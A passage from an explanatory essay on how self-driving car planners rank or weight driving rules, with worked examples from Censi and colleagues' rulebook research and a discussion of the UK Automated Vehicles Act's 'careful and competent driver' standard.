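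The results suggest that ranking rules instead of weighting them needn't conflict badly with people's judgement. They are weaker evidence about rare situations, where the two methods are most likely to disagree. A weighted sum can accept a tiny loss on a major rule in exchange for a large gain on a minor one, which a ranking never allows. A ranking could therefore match most everyday choices and still be wrong whenever this trade-off arises. The annotators, like the raters in the earlier studies, also judged the drives only from outside the car.

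### What a strict ranking gets wrong

The most serious objection to ranking rules is that a tiny gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. Suppose parked cars on the far side of the street leave too little room for a 1 m gap beside the van. The car can cross the line briefly and leave 0.90 m, or drive on the wrong side for another 40 m and leave 0.92 m. If the gap ranks above the lane, the car must drive the extra 40 m on the wrong side to gain 2 cm. With a weighted sum, the 2 cm would be too small to affect the choice.

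The designer can soften this by rounding the gap to the nearest 10 cm or by treating anything above 0.8 m as good enough. Both fixes work, but the designer must then decide what difference on one rule is too small to matter, and choosing weights requires the same kind of judgement.

Safety is harder to rank, because every drive carries some risk. If the top rule is to minimise expected harm to people, and arriving ranks lower, the best plan is not to drive at all. Censi and colleagues avoid this problem in their definitions by ranking what actually happens in a drive, but a planner has to choose before it knows what will happen. In practice, the designer has to set a level of risk below which the top rule counts as satisfied. That level is a risk tolerance, which published reward functions did badly on when tested, although a ranking makes it easier to find.

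A short planning horizon causes another problem. Suppose an oncoming car will reach the van in three seconds and take five more to clear it. The sensible plan is to wait and then cross the line. But a planner with a six-second horizon cannot include the crossing, so waiting counts as staying blocked. Crossing immediately would cause a collision, and avoiding collisions ranks above everything else. The car therefore squeezes past the van with a gap of 0.3 m, under the same ranking that produced the best behaviour on the empty street. The designer could count a car as blocked only after it has waited for 30 seconds, but must then choose that number too.

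Ranking rules can also lead to morally uncomfortable choices. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues gave their planner false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 m ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the oncoming lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner chose to swerve and hit the vehicle in the oncoming lane, because swerving gave the car more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, the planner chose to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side.

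Under the second ranking, the car accepts a faster impact to avoid being at fault. Censi and colleagues say the example captures the idea behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which also aims to keep the car from causing a crash. Many people would defend this choice, since the driver in the oncoming lane had done nothing wrong. But under a strict ranking, the car would make the same choice even if swerving meant a scratched bumper and staying in lane meant a death. To avoid that, a designer would have to rank serious injury above fault, and then decide what counts as serious.

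A rulebook can still include weights. Censi and colleagues allow the designer to combine rules of equal rank in a weighted sum. They did this for a lane change near a junction, with one rule against changing lanes too late and another against turning sharply, and the planned path depended on how the two rules were weighted.

A forgotten rule is also hard to add later. New rules are proven to leave existing preferences intact only when they are added at the bottom of the ranking. A missing safety rule belongs near the top, where it can change decisions that engineers have already tested. The rulebook in nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

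Despite these problems, priorities are easier for outsiders to dispute than bare weights, as are prices in money. Censi and colleagues say that nearly all the priorities below human safety are open to debate. They want national or global regulations, not engineers, to settle those that concern safety and liability, after public discussion.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A vehicle must also be able to drive legally, which the Act defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, not as perfect compliance.

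The phrase comes from existing British law, under which a driver commits careless driving when their driving falls below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver. Courts apply this test after the event to the facts of one case, much as racing stewards judge a collision. They can take account of the van, the empty road and the queue behind without having ranked them beforehand.

The Act is not yet fully in operation. Under the timetable the government announced in June 2025, small pilots of taxi and bus services without a safety driver could start in spring 2026, and the full Act would take effect in the second half of 2027. The government also asked for evidence that summer on what the safety principles should contain.

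A careful and competent driver does not wait behind a delivery van for half an hour when the road is clear, so a planner built entirely from hard constraints would match the standard poorly. Such a driver also does not roll through stop signs because other people do. The standard is stricter than average driving, so a designer cannot meet it by copying what most drivers do.

It does not specify how to measure the result. If safety means the number of crashes across a fleet, a company could meet the standard with cars that regularly break an important rule. Waymo says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers repeats in his report on the recalls. California's regulator, worried about people working behind the cones, nevertheless took the cars off the state's freeways over incidents in which, according to Waymo, nobody was hurt.

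The standard also gives no distances, waiting times or priorities. Careful people differ over how long to wait behind a van and how much room to leave when they pass it, but a planner must have both values before the car reaches the van. One manufacturer could rank leaving a wide gap above staying on its side of the centre line, another could do the reverse, and each could argue that its car drives like a careful and competent person.
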